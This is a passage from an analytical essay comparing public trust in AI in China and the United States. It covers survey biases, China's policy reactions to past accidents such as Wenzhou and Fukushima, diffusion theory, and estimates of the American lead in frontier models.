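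Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used this method in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found a larger effect. More than 90 percent of their respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent.

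Neither study asked about AI, and telling a pollster that you distrust chatbots is surely less risky than saying you oppose the Party. Suppose, as an extreme case, that caution inflated every Chinese result by 40 percentage points. Trust in AI would fall to 47 percent and the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks to 45 percent, both above the American figures of 32 and 38 percent. Enthusiasm would fall to 14 percent, slightly below the American 17 percent. So caution alone is unlikely to explain the gap in trust, but caution and an unrepresentative sample together could explain much of it.

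Some Chinese respondents may tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Edelman asked whether people felt that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85 percent agreed, compared with 48 percent of Americans who trusted it. Chinese respondents also gave unusually high ratings on other questions, with 84 percent trusting online technology influencers to tell the truth about AI, compared with 27 percent of Americans. The answers about AI being forced on people could have other explanations. AI may be harder to avoid in China and people may not mind, or the Chinese translation may have sounded milder than the English.

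Questions that make people choose between two opposing statements avoid this problem, because a respondent can't agree with both. Edelman asked several such questions about the effects of AI, and the gap between China and the United States ranged from 26 to 40 points. This range is a better guide to how far apart the two countries are than the 55-point gap in trust, though the questions also differed in subject, since these were about AI's effects rather than trust.

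General optimism explains some of the remaining difference. In Edelman's yearly Trust Barometer (2026), which averages trust in business, government, the media and nongovernmental organisations, China scored 80 and the United States 47. Trust in AI was higher than this average in China but 15 points below it in the United States. Americans therefore seem to have particular doubts about AI, beyond their distrust of many institutions.

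### Jobs, experience and trust

Fear of losing jobs is probably the best-supported explanation for those doubts. In a 2024 Pew survey included in Stanford's AI Index, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5 percent expected more. Edelman found that 70 percent of Americans thought business leaders would not be fully honest with employees about AI job cuts, compared with 39 percent of Chinese respondents. Chinese respondents were also much less likely than Americans to expect to be left behind.

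Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* argues that this fear is connected to a common American belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Among people in 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Navigator's data are consistent with this argument, since 49 percent of economically anxious Americans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of those who felt confident about their finances or the economy.

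Chinese people may expect to share in the gains from AI because most Chinese adults have seen incomes rise rapidly as new technology arrived. Many Americans associate new technology with closed factories. But rapid growth can't be necessary for trust in AI, because Brazil's economy has grown slowly for more than a decade and 67 percent of Brazilians surveyed by Edelman said they trusted AI.

Direct experience of AI may matter too. Edelman found that 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American employees. In the four other countries, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who said it had made no difference. Navigator found that frequent American users were more hopeful than anxious, while people who rarely or never used AI were far more anxious. It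 is unclear whether using AI improves people's views of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it and keep using it.

The effect of media coverage is harder to measure. Chinese authorities control the news, while American journalists can report on lawsuits and break-ins at length. Edelman asked what would make people more enthusiastic about AI. Among Americans, the least popular of the 13 options was fewer media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios", which 38 percent chose. The most popular, at 64 percent, was more evidence that AI was having a positive impact on the country. People are poor judges of what influences them, so these answers don't rule out a large media effect.

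### Whether democracy explains the difference

China's political system can't be the only reason for its positive results, because people in several democracies give similar answers. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country said it made them nervous. Trust in AI is also high in Brazil, which has elections and a free press. Indonesia scored 73 and India 74 in Edelman's Trust Barometer, not far below China.

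Ipsos found that people in Britain, Canada and Australia, like Americans, were more nervous and less excited about AI than the global average. These other English-speaking countries have different governments and few of the leading AI companies, so American politics can't fully explain Americans' attitudes.

Trust in institutions may not fully explain attitudes toward AI, because people can evidently distrust their institutions without expecting AI to take their jobs. Japan and South Korea scored only 38 and 46 in the Trust Barometer, and just 32 percent of Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, almost as low as the American 31 percent. But more than 60 percent of people in each country expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, according to the AI Index. In the United States, 67 percent expected the opposite.

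Optimism about AI is more closely related to national wealth than to democracy, and is most common in middle-income countries. Singapore is an exception, since it is rich and very positive about AI. Authoritarian governments might still make people more enthusiastic about AI, or less willing to admit that they aren't, since people in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia report high AI use and trust at work, as people in China do.

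### Attitudes today and reactions to a disaster

All of these surveys measure opinion in countries that have not had an AI disaster. Current trust may not predict what would happen after one, because support for a technology can fall quickly. Most Americans wanted more nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Opinion can also change without a disaster. In India, Ipsos found that the share of people nervous about AI rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

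A trusting public might forgive an accident as part of progress, or it might feel betrayed. The Chinese results do little to show which is more likely. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, so its poll can't show whether they would believe an official account of a disaster.

The American results are more informative because pollsters can ask about regulators and politicians directly. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Americans had less confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI responsibly than people in any of the other 29 countries with published results. In a Pew survey that spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Even by Pew's more favourable result, about half the country might doubt a government assurance that AI was safe to use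 again.

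## Whether China's political system protects its AI industry

Polls can't show how Chinese people would react to an AI disaster, but China's many accidents and protests involving other technologies are a good test of the premise that the United States is more exposed than China to a political setback. Chinese leaders don't have to fear voters, but they have often restricted a technology within weeks of an accident.

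### Reasons to expect protection

China has no competitive elections, so no candidate can campaign on halting data centers, as Gina Hinojosa did in Texas. The authorities can also limit news of an accident and discourage lawsuits over it. After a fatal train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, local lawyers received a notice not to take cases from the victims' families, on the grounds that the accident affected social stability. The city's justice bureau later apologized and blamed the lawyers' association for the wording.

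The government has also committed to spreading AI through the economy. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China mainly wants good-enough AI in as many industries as possible. He thinks only one or two Chinese labs are trying to match human intelligence. If he is right, a halt to training the largest models would disrupt China's plans less than America's, but a loss of trust among hospitals and factories could disrupt China's more.

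Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue in their Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that censorship could make a disaster more likely. The public can't demand safer practices after accidents it never hears about, so companies have little reason to adopt them. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". People who rarely hear about failures become optimistic about new technology, as Chinese survey results suggest, and tolerate more risk. Officials also hide bad news from their superiors to protect their careers, so small problems grow. For example, the government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months while the virus spread abroad.

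In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that hard lessons had made Americans warier of technology. She did not expect the same change in China soon, because Chinese media don't report such lessons.

If censorship halved the political damage from a disaster but doubled the chance of one, China would gain nothing on average. Drexel and Kelley accept that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures because it develops the most advanced systems.

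The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that China is especially accident-prone. He told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. American aviation officials held China up as a model when helping India improve. Chinese aviation workers had been afraid to report mistakes, so the authorities punished people for failing to report them. Ding also credits international industry associations, in which companies share safety data confidentially and put pressure on the worst performers.

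His examples show that a country can learn from accidents without a free press, but AI may be harder to manage in this way. One airline's crash hurts the reputation of all airlines, so they have a reason to help the weaker ones. Nuclear companies formed their worldwide association only after Chernobyl, and AI has no equivalent.

### The Wenzhou collision

On July 23, 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring almost 200. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then wrongly showed the track as clear. Workers broke up and buried some of the wrecked carriages soon afterwards, which angered the public. Propaganda officials tried to restrict coverage, but many journalists, including some at state-owned outlets, ignored them.

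Drexel and Kelley say the government's promises of reform after Wenzhou did little for public safety. But China has not had another high-speed rail accident on that scale, and the government's first response was severe. Eighteen days after the collision, the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approval of new railway projects, according to *China suspends new railway projects after crash*. It also ordered trains to run about 30 miles per hour slower. The Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains* describes this as the first network-wide speed cut since China began expanding its railways in 1997. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the authorities also halted production of some bullet trains.

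Railway construction slumped for about a year after the crash. Xinhua reported in *China to spend less on railway construction in '12* (2011) that the government's response to the crash had almost halted construction, and that spending on railway infrastructure fell from more than 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011. Total railway investment in the first half of 2012 was 36 percent lower than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Railway investment slumps by 100b yuan* (2012).

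Investment then recovered quickly. It averaged about 30 billion yuan a month in the first half of 2012. From July to November, it averaged about 66 billion a month, based on the total in Caixin's *Ministry Spends More than 500 Bln Yuan on Railway Fixed-asset Investment* (2012). The railway ministry also raised its 2012 target from 500 billion to 630 billion yuan.

The slump had other causes besides the collision. The railway minister had lost his job in a corruption scandal that February, and the ministry had slowed some trains in April. In October, a tunnel expert revealed that work on about 10,000 km of lines had stopped, according to China Daily's *Putting high-speed travel back on track* (2011). The ministry had used up its stimulus money and could not borrow more, partly because of tight monetary policy and partly because the crash had damaged its reputation. Even a state-run industry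 could therefore lose its lenders' confidence after an accident.

Trains returned to 350 km/h on the Beijing–Shanghai line in September 2017, six years after the collision, according to Xinhua's *China begins to restore 350 kmh bullet train* (2017). The crash can't explain the whole delay, because the line had opened at the lower speed a month before the crash. Neither the slower trains nor the pause in construction did lasting damage to China's position in high-speed rail. China had about 8,500 km of high-speed railway in 2011. By the end of 2025 it had 50,400 km, the largest network in the world, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026).

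### Nuclear power after Fukushima

China also restricted nuclear power after an accident in another country. On March 16, 2011, five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the State Council halted approvals for new reactors. It suspended four units that were about to start construction but let work continue on 25 others, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*. China's operating reactors kept running, unlike Japan's.

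The halt lasted 19 months. In October 2012 the government decided to approve a small number of projects a year and allow only newer designs, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. This was much less ambitious than before the disaster, when some energy officials had suggested that China would start as many as 40 nuclear projects between 2011 and 2015 (Lan, 2012, *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*).

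Inland plants have waited much longer. At least seven inland provinces had applied to host a plant before Fukushima, but the government ruled out approving inland sites through 2015, according to Eco-Business' *China to approve only “small amount” of nuclear reactors before 2015*. In 2014 it asked only for feasibility studies, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. About 31 inland sites had passed preliminary reviews by 2015, Focus Taiwan reported, yet China still has no inland nuclear power plant. The eight reactors the State Council approved in July 2026 are all in coastal provinces, according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026).

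Public opposition was probably one reason for the delay in building inland plants. Retired officials in Wangjiang, a county in Anhui province, petitioned against a plant planned across the Yangtze River at Pengze, and their county government supported them. But central officials also had their own reasons for caution. Inland plants need river water for cooling, and an accident could contaminate drinking water for millions of people.

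The coastal programme recovered, though not completely. China approved at least ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, according to *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. But China missed its targets of 58 gigawatts of capacity by 2020 and 70 by 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) attributes this partly to the disruption after Fukushima and partly to supply problems after the COVID-19 pandemic.

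China paused reactor approvals after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and it might also pause Chinese AI models after a grave AI accident in the United States. Both countries would then slow down, and the American lead could shrink much less than the domestic-disaster argument predicts, because that argument assumes China would keep advancing.

### Protests and consumer resistance

Chinese protesters have also stopped projects before any accident. In June 2007, thousands of people marched in the coastal city of Xiamen against a proposed plant that would make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. The authorities moved the plant to nearby Zhangzhou, where it opened in 2013. In July 2013, hundreds of people in Jiangmen, Guangdong, protested against a planned 37-billion-yuan uranium-processing plant, and local officials cancelled it the next day.

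In August 2016, Lianyungang, a port north of Shanghai, suspended plans to host a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant after several days of protests. China and the French company Areva had been discussing the plant, and years later they still had no deal. The protests don't fully explain this, since the two sides also disagreed about the price.

Local officials had good reason to give in quickly, because their superiors hold them responsible for unrest. But the resulting restrictions were narrow. Protesters in Xiamen got a chemical plant moved but did not stop China from building others, much as a ban in one Ohio town may send a data center elsewhere. China also has no equivalent of the statewide ballot measures that could spread such bans, and the police can detain people who try to organise a national campaign.

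Resistance to genetically modified (GM) food had a much broader effect. In 2009, China's agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two kinds of GM rice and one kind of GM corn. Opponents campaigned against the crops for years, and the government never let farmers grow the rice commercially. It first licensed companies to produce and sell GM corn seed in December 2023. In a national survey by Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker (2018), 47 percent of Chinese consumers had a negative view of GM food and 12 percent had a positive one.

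China's leaders wanted GM crops, and the state-owned company ChemChina paid about $43 billion for the Swiss seed company Syngenta in 2017. But state support didn't guarantee that the government would override public opposition. Censorship didn't prevent that opposition either, probably because many campaigners described GM crops as a foreign threat to China and didn't directly challenge the Communist Party. Critics of AI might have similar freedom if they blamed a foreign company, but much less if they blamed a government system.

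Chinese consumers can also stop buying a product after an accident. In 2008, infant formula contaminated with melamine killed at least six babies and made about 300,000 ill. Many parents switched to foreign brands, and Chinese companies needed about a decade to win back roughly half of the market. Chinese AI companies have more protection from foreign competitors because the government blocks ChatGPT and many other American services. But businesses that lost trust in Chinese AI could still use less of it, which would slow its spread.

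### Cars, robotaxis and chatbots

China's response to AI accidents has so far been quick and fairly narrow. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the car had been driving at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on. The system detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took control only a few seconds before the crash.

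The crash led to stricter rules for existing products but did not stop the government from approving more advanced ones. Eighteen days after the crash, the industry ministry met carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished software on customers. In September 2025, it proposed mandatory safety standards for driver assistance that would take effect in 2027, and Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars to update their software. But in December, the ministry approved the country's first two models that could drive themselves in limited conditions without the driver watching the road.

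In 2024, Wuhan residents complained that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the internet company Baidu, drove too slowly and blocked traffic. Taxi drivers feared for their incomes. One car hit a pedestrian that July, and Baidu said the person had been crossing against a red light. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The service still grew from about 900,000 rides in the second quarter of 2024 to 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025. These incidents were much less serious than the Xiaomi crash, so the growth doesn't show how officials would respond if a robotaxi killed several people.

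China regulated human-like chatbots more broadly than American states did. Its rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over if a user mentioned suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The draft also covered emotional dependence among adults, while most of the American rules protect only minors.

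The government did not need a famous death or a lawsuit to write these rules. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese officials consider virtual girlfriends and boyfriends unhealthy. He also said that regulators had checked 700 or 800 AI models before release and that AI labs are liable for harm they cause. Like Sheehan, he thinks regulation has not slowed Chinese companies much, but he does not estimate how fast they would have developed without it.

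### Restrictions from the state

A Chinese AI company may be safe from angry voters but still vulnerable to its own government, which began a crackdown on technology companies in November 2020 without an accident to prompt it. After Jack Ma criticized regulators, officials stopped Ant Group from raising at least $34 billion, two days before its shares were due to start trading. They had concerns about financial risk, but the timing suggests that political control mattered too.

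The campaign lasted almost three years and spread to unrelated businesses. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, and in July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores. That month, the government also banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 workers. Investors widely saw Ant's fine of nearly $1 billion in July 2023 as the end of the campaign.

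Parents had complained about the cost of tutoring, so the crackdown had some connection to public opinion. But no election or court case forced the government to act, and tutoring companies had little chance of stopping it. American AI companies have more ways to resist restrictions. They can sue, lobby Congress or support sympathetic candidates, and they had persuaded many Republicans to oppose state AI laws before the 2026 elections.

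The Chinese state has also interfered directly with AI development. Wang and Gewirtz, who made the Ant comparison in their criticism of American policy, say it has tried to help Chinese chipmakers by blocking companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. It has also restricted some AI researchers' travel abroad and ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. The chip limit matters most to the frontier lead because it can deprive Chinese labs of computing power now in the hope of making China less dependent on American suppliers later.

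Some restrictions may have unexpected benefits for AI. Graylin says in the same Council on Foreign Relations interview that limits on computerised stock trading pushed the hedge fund High-Flyer into AI, where it created DeepSeek. This is probably too simple, because High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips by 2021 and founded DeepSeek in 2023, before the toughest trading limits in 2024.

### A different kind of exposure

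China is not insulated from setbacks, and it seems to react at least as quickly as the United States. Its government froze reactor approvals within days of the Fukushima accident and railway approvals within weeks of the Wenzhou train collision, while Congress took more than a year to pass its oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Chinese restrictions can also last, and inland provinces have now waited more than 15 years for a reactor.

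China differs from the United States mainly in that a few leaders can decide how far a restriction goes. After an accident that embarrassed only one company, they could punish that company, limit news coverage and let other developers continue, which would leave China's AI industry better protected than America's. They would probably act much more forcefully if an AI system threatened the Party's control, for example by spreading political material that censors could not stop. Such an event might kill nobody and cause little public alarm.

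It is therefore reasonable to think America is more exposed than China to lawsuits, elections and local bans on data centers, but the argument is weaker for a sudden national halt. American courts or legislators could delay or narrow a president's order, while Chinese companies would have to persuade the leaders who had ordered the halt. Those leaders could also reverse it quickly. China kept strict COVID-19 controls for almost three years, then abandoned most of them within weeks of nationwide protests in November 2022.

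## How far AI leadership depends on public trust

A disaster or a backlash could restrict AI in either country, but the effect on leadership depends on whether it matters more to build the best models or to spread AI through the economy. A company needs investors, engineers and computing power to build the best model, and it can often succeed even if the public dislikes it. Spreading AI through the economy takes millions of separate decisions by employers, doctors, teachers and customers, any of whom can refuse to use it. A disaster would therefore damage the US lead in building models mainly through new laws and data center bans, but it could set back adoption even if Congress did nothing.

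### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who praised China's aviation safety record, makes the best-known case for diffusion in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. Ding told The Wire China that these technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries, and reach their full effect only after those industries change other technologies to fit. This takes a long time. Ding says in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that American productivity didn't benefit from electricity until four decades after the first dynamo.

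Ding argues that growth lasts longer when ordinary companies in every industry adopt a technology, and that over decades, faster growth pays for military and political power. He rejects the idea that a country rises by inventing new products and dominating exports until others copy them, because he thinks that advantage is brief.

Japan is one of Ding's main cases. From the 1960s, it won a commanding share of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But Japanese businesses adopted computers more slowly than American ones, and Japan's productivity never grew fast enough for long enough to overtake America's. Ding argues that adoption was slower because Japan could not train and attract as many software engineers as the United States. Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s,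 so the case can't show how much of its decline was due to slow computerisation.

Under this theory, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. It also needs institutions, such as vocational schools and links between universities and companies, that spread knowledge beyond the leading laboratories. Ding gives the example of a graduate of an ordinary Chinese vocational school who runs an automated warehouse.

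In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) found China weak at diffusion. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global index into those measuring innovation and those measuring diffusion. China's average world ranking was about 14 for innovation and 47 for diffusion, while the American averages were 12 and 27. He concluded that American regulation would not let China race ahead.

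These figures are now old, and others disagree about who is ahead. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five AI races, including one to use AI throughout the economy. They think American companies excel in software but have fallen behind China in manufacturing, where China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

### How others add trust

Public trust is not one of Ding's main variables. He told The Wire China that, besides skills, diffusion depends on national income, common technical standards and competition between companies.

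In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) combine his theory with a claim about trust. They argue that people who doubt AI's safety or fairness will resist using it at work and at home, so deployment will stall. They therefore see outside testing, open rules and protection for workers as conditions for progress. If they are right, a disaster would directly reduce American leadership by making people unwilling to use AI.

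Most of the evidence for this argument shows that China deploys a lot of technology and that Chinese people say they trust AI, but not that one causes the other. One example is China's 18 fully automated port terminals, but a port operator doesn't need the public's trust to automate a crane. It may need its workers' consent. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated equipment. They were worried about losing their jobs, so better safety testing would not have reassured them.

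Klaassen and McDonald's medical example is even weaker. They write that virtual doctors at Agent Hospital, a Tsinghua University project, treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy. In the 2024 paper that introduced the project, the patients were AI agents too, and the 93 percent was a score on medical exam questions about respiratory diseases. They also report that 260 Chinese hospitals have adopted DeepSeek's models, which is more relevant, though the figure doesn't show how much doctors rely on them.

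### Trust and reliability

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and reliability is performance good enough to justify that trust. A disaster can destroy trust even in systems that work well, as Fukushima did with German reactors. Advertising can also increase trust in unreliable systems.

METR, the organisation that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in, measures how reliably AI models complete tasks of different lengths, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2025, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Newer models can handle far longer tasks, but the tasks they complete 80 percent of the time are still much shorter than those they complete half the time.

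Even 80 percent is too low for many purposes. If a model gets each step of a five-step job right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the whole job correctly only about a third of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated and nobody fixes them. A programmer may accept this because running the code often exposes a mistake within seconds, but a doctor may not find out about a wrong dose until it has harmed the patient.

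A hospital that refuses to rely on such a model is therefore being sensible, and persuading it to trust the model more would make an accident more likely. Klaassen and McDonald's proposal for independent testing is better than a publicity campaign because it could both improve reliability and give people a reason for trust. But people also have to believe the testers, and about half of Americans already doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively.

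### Whether distrust slows use

Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but they have kept using it more. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 28.3 percent in the second half of 2025. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide.

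The United States still ranked only 21st in AI use. The United Arab Emirates (70.1 percent) and Singapore (63.4 percent) ranked first and second, and people in both countries are positive about AI, which fits Klaassen and McDonald's argument. But Britain (42.2 percent), Australia (39.5 percent) and Canada (37.3 percent) also ranked above the United States, although Ipsos found people there more nervous and less excited about AI than the global average. Trust can't explain why people in those three countries use AI more than Americans do.

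South Korea had the largest rise of any country in the top 25, gaining 6.4 percentage points to reach 37.1 percent. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. The company sells AI products and has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that writes poor Korean is of little use to most Koreans, however much they trust it.

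The comparison with China is much less certain. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports earlier Microsoft estimates of AI use of 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China. Taken alone, these estimates suggest that China, the more trusting country, uses AI less. But Microsoft bases them partly on data from Windows devices, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage of parts of China is limited.

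The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or about 36.5 percent of the population. That is more than double Microsoft's estimate. Edelman's survey of employees also found that weekly use at work was more common in China than in the United States. It is therefore unclear which country is ahead in AI use.

Figures for companies are no better. Klaassen and McDonald say only 40 percent of American and European companies have built AI into their work, but give no Chinese figure for comparison. Surveys also define adoption differently, from one employee using a chatbot to a company reorganising its factories.

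Studies suggest that distrust is only part of why people don't use AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Kathryn Bonney and colleagues analysed a US Census Bureau survey of businesses from September 2023 to February 2024. The most common reason businesses gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to them. Some of those companies would probably answer differently now that models can do more.

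*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. Many thought ChatGPT could make them more productive, but employers' restrictions and a perceived need for training limited their use of it. The need for training supports Ding's emphasis on skills. The restrictions could be a form of distrust, because employers may fear that staff will give a chatbot confidential data or pass on its mistakes to customers.

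### Why people use a technology they dislike

People can use a chatbot without approving of the AI industry. A student who saves an hour with ChatGPT keeps the whole hour, but refusing to use it would do almost nothing to protect her future job or lower her parents' electricity bill. She can reasonably use it and still vote for a candidate who wants to restrict the industry. Other people have little choice about using AI, because their employer requires it or their search engine has it built in.

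The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, makes a similar point about the 2026 midterms, arguing that Americans who use AI every day while demanding limits on the industry understand the trade-offs.

American data give this some support. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* says college students are among the most vocal about AI's risks but also help lead its adoption. Average use is 28.6 percent in counties with larger shares of people aged 18 to 24, compared with 20.3 percent elsewhere. County averages can't show that the same students are both worried and using AI. The gap between metropolitan counties (32.9 percent) and rural ones (16.2 percent) is larger, and it probably has more to do with the kinds of jobs people have than with trust.

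These figures count anyone who has used a generative AI product during the period, so they could keep rising after a disaster even if people became much more careful about how they used AI. Someone might still ask a chatbot to draft an email but stop letting an AI agent pay bills. In Ding's theory, the large gains come when businesses change how they work, which requires more trust than asking a chatbot for a draft.

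### Where people can refuse

Trust matters most where an institution decides for many people at once and has to answer to them. The Trump administration accepted part of this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It called slow adoption the main bottleneck and said critical sectors such as health care were especially slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

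Hospital doctors and nurses can refuse to rely on an AI system, and they have good reason to if they could be blamed for its errors. Legislators can also forbid a use altogether, as Illinois did in August 2025 when it banned AI from providing therapy. Therapists there can still use it for administrative work.

Schools have to answer to parents, who have stopped a large technology project before. In 2013, a nonprofit called inBloom began offering American school systems a shared database of student records, with $100 million in funding, mostly from the Gates Foundation. Parents feared for their children's privacy, states withdrew, and inBloom closed in April 2014. Nobody had shown that the database had leaked or been misused.

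Government agencies can lose permission to use a technology while private use continues. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, but the ban did not apply to private businesses. If an AI disaster led to similar bans, the government might fall behind in using AI even as companies moved ahead.

Physical infrastructure depends most visibly on public consent because it occupies land and public roads. Ohio towns have banned large data centers, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways they were already using. In each case, officials or voters could stop the technology without persuading any customers to give it up.

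The right way to win consent depends on why people object. In the post *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026), a student fellow at Georgetown University's law school, thinks Americans hear too little about AI's benefits and that one-sided backlash could harm competitiveness. He wants the government to offer useful AI services, such as help with tax returns. This might win over people who think AI does nothing for them, but it wouldn't address a parent's worries about privacy. It could also backfire if the tax assistant made expensive mistakes.

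### If there is no race to win

The domestic-disaster argument assumes that losing AI leadership would be a serious harm. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, questions this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He asks who won the electricity race or the car race. Inventors and companies became rich, but in his view the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has both.

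Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber, where a country that falls behind has slightly worse planes. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if a model could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, but the developers would have almost no time to correct a dangerous system. He therefore criticises people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when dismissing its dangers, then say that America must win the race no matter what.

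In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson add that leads in AI are hard to keep because knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers can also switch between models easily, so being first doesn't secure a market.

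Even the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Janet Egan works, rejects part of the race metaphor. It says that AI has no clear endpoint and that the country with the best models won't necessarily gain the economic and military advantage (CNAS, 2025).

Ding would not fully accept Alexander's historical claim. He agrees that the competition has no finish line, and in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) he calls it a "diffusion marathon". But he thinks the United States overtook Britain before the First World War partly because American manufacturers were quicker to use machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Every rich country eventually had those tools, but a technology that spreads everywhere can still change which country is strongest if one country uses it widely for decades before the others do.

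A short interruption matters much less in a race without a finish line. If knowledge spreads as easily as Arbel and Tokson believe, China could catch up during an American pause, but American companies could also learn from Chinese ones and recover afterwards. The three weeks when Anthropic's models were unavailable would matter little in a competition lasting decades. A restriction that lasted 20 years, or a generation of doctors who refused to use AI, could still do serious harm.

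The damage to US leadership also depends on the type of restriction. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept long leads in technologies that depend on factories, large investments and practical experience, such as the machines that make advanced chips. They see data centers and power generation as part of any lasting American lead in AI. Countries can copy ideas much faster than they can build power stations, so a long moratorium on data centers would do more damage than a brief ban on releasing new models.

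Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, but no more than a lead in any other competitive industry. They would define leadership as having AI that is more useful, reliable and safe. Because that definition already includes safety, it can't persuade someone who cares only whether America or China has the more capable models. It also leaves open whether customers would pay more for a safer model, when many of them now choose by price, speed and ability.

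## Comparing the size of the two threats

Judging whether a domestic disaster is the greatest threat to American AI leadership requires measuring it and the threat from China in the same unit. The most practical unit is months of lead. If the best Chinese model today matches the best American model of seven months ago, the American lead is seven months. This unit only measures the lead in frontier models, since nobody has a comparable measure of how far ahead a country is in using AI.

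### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

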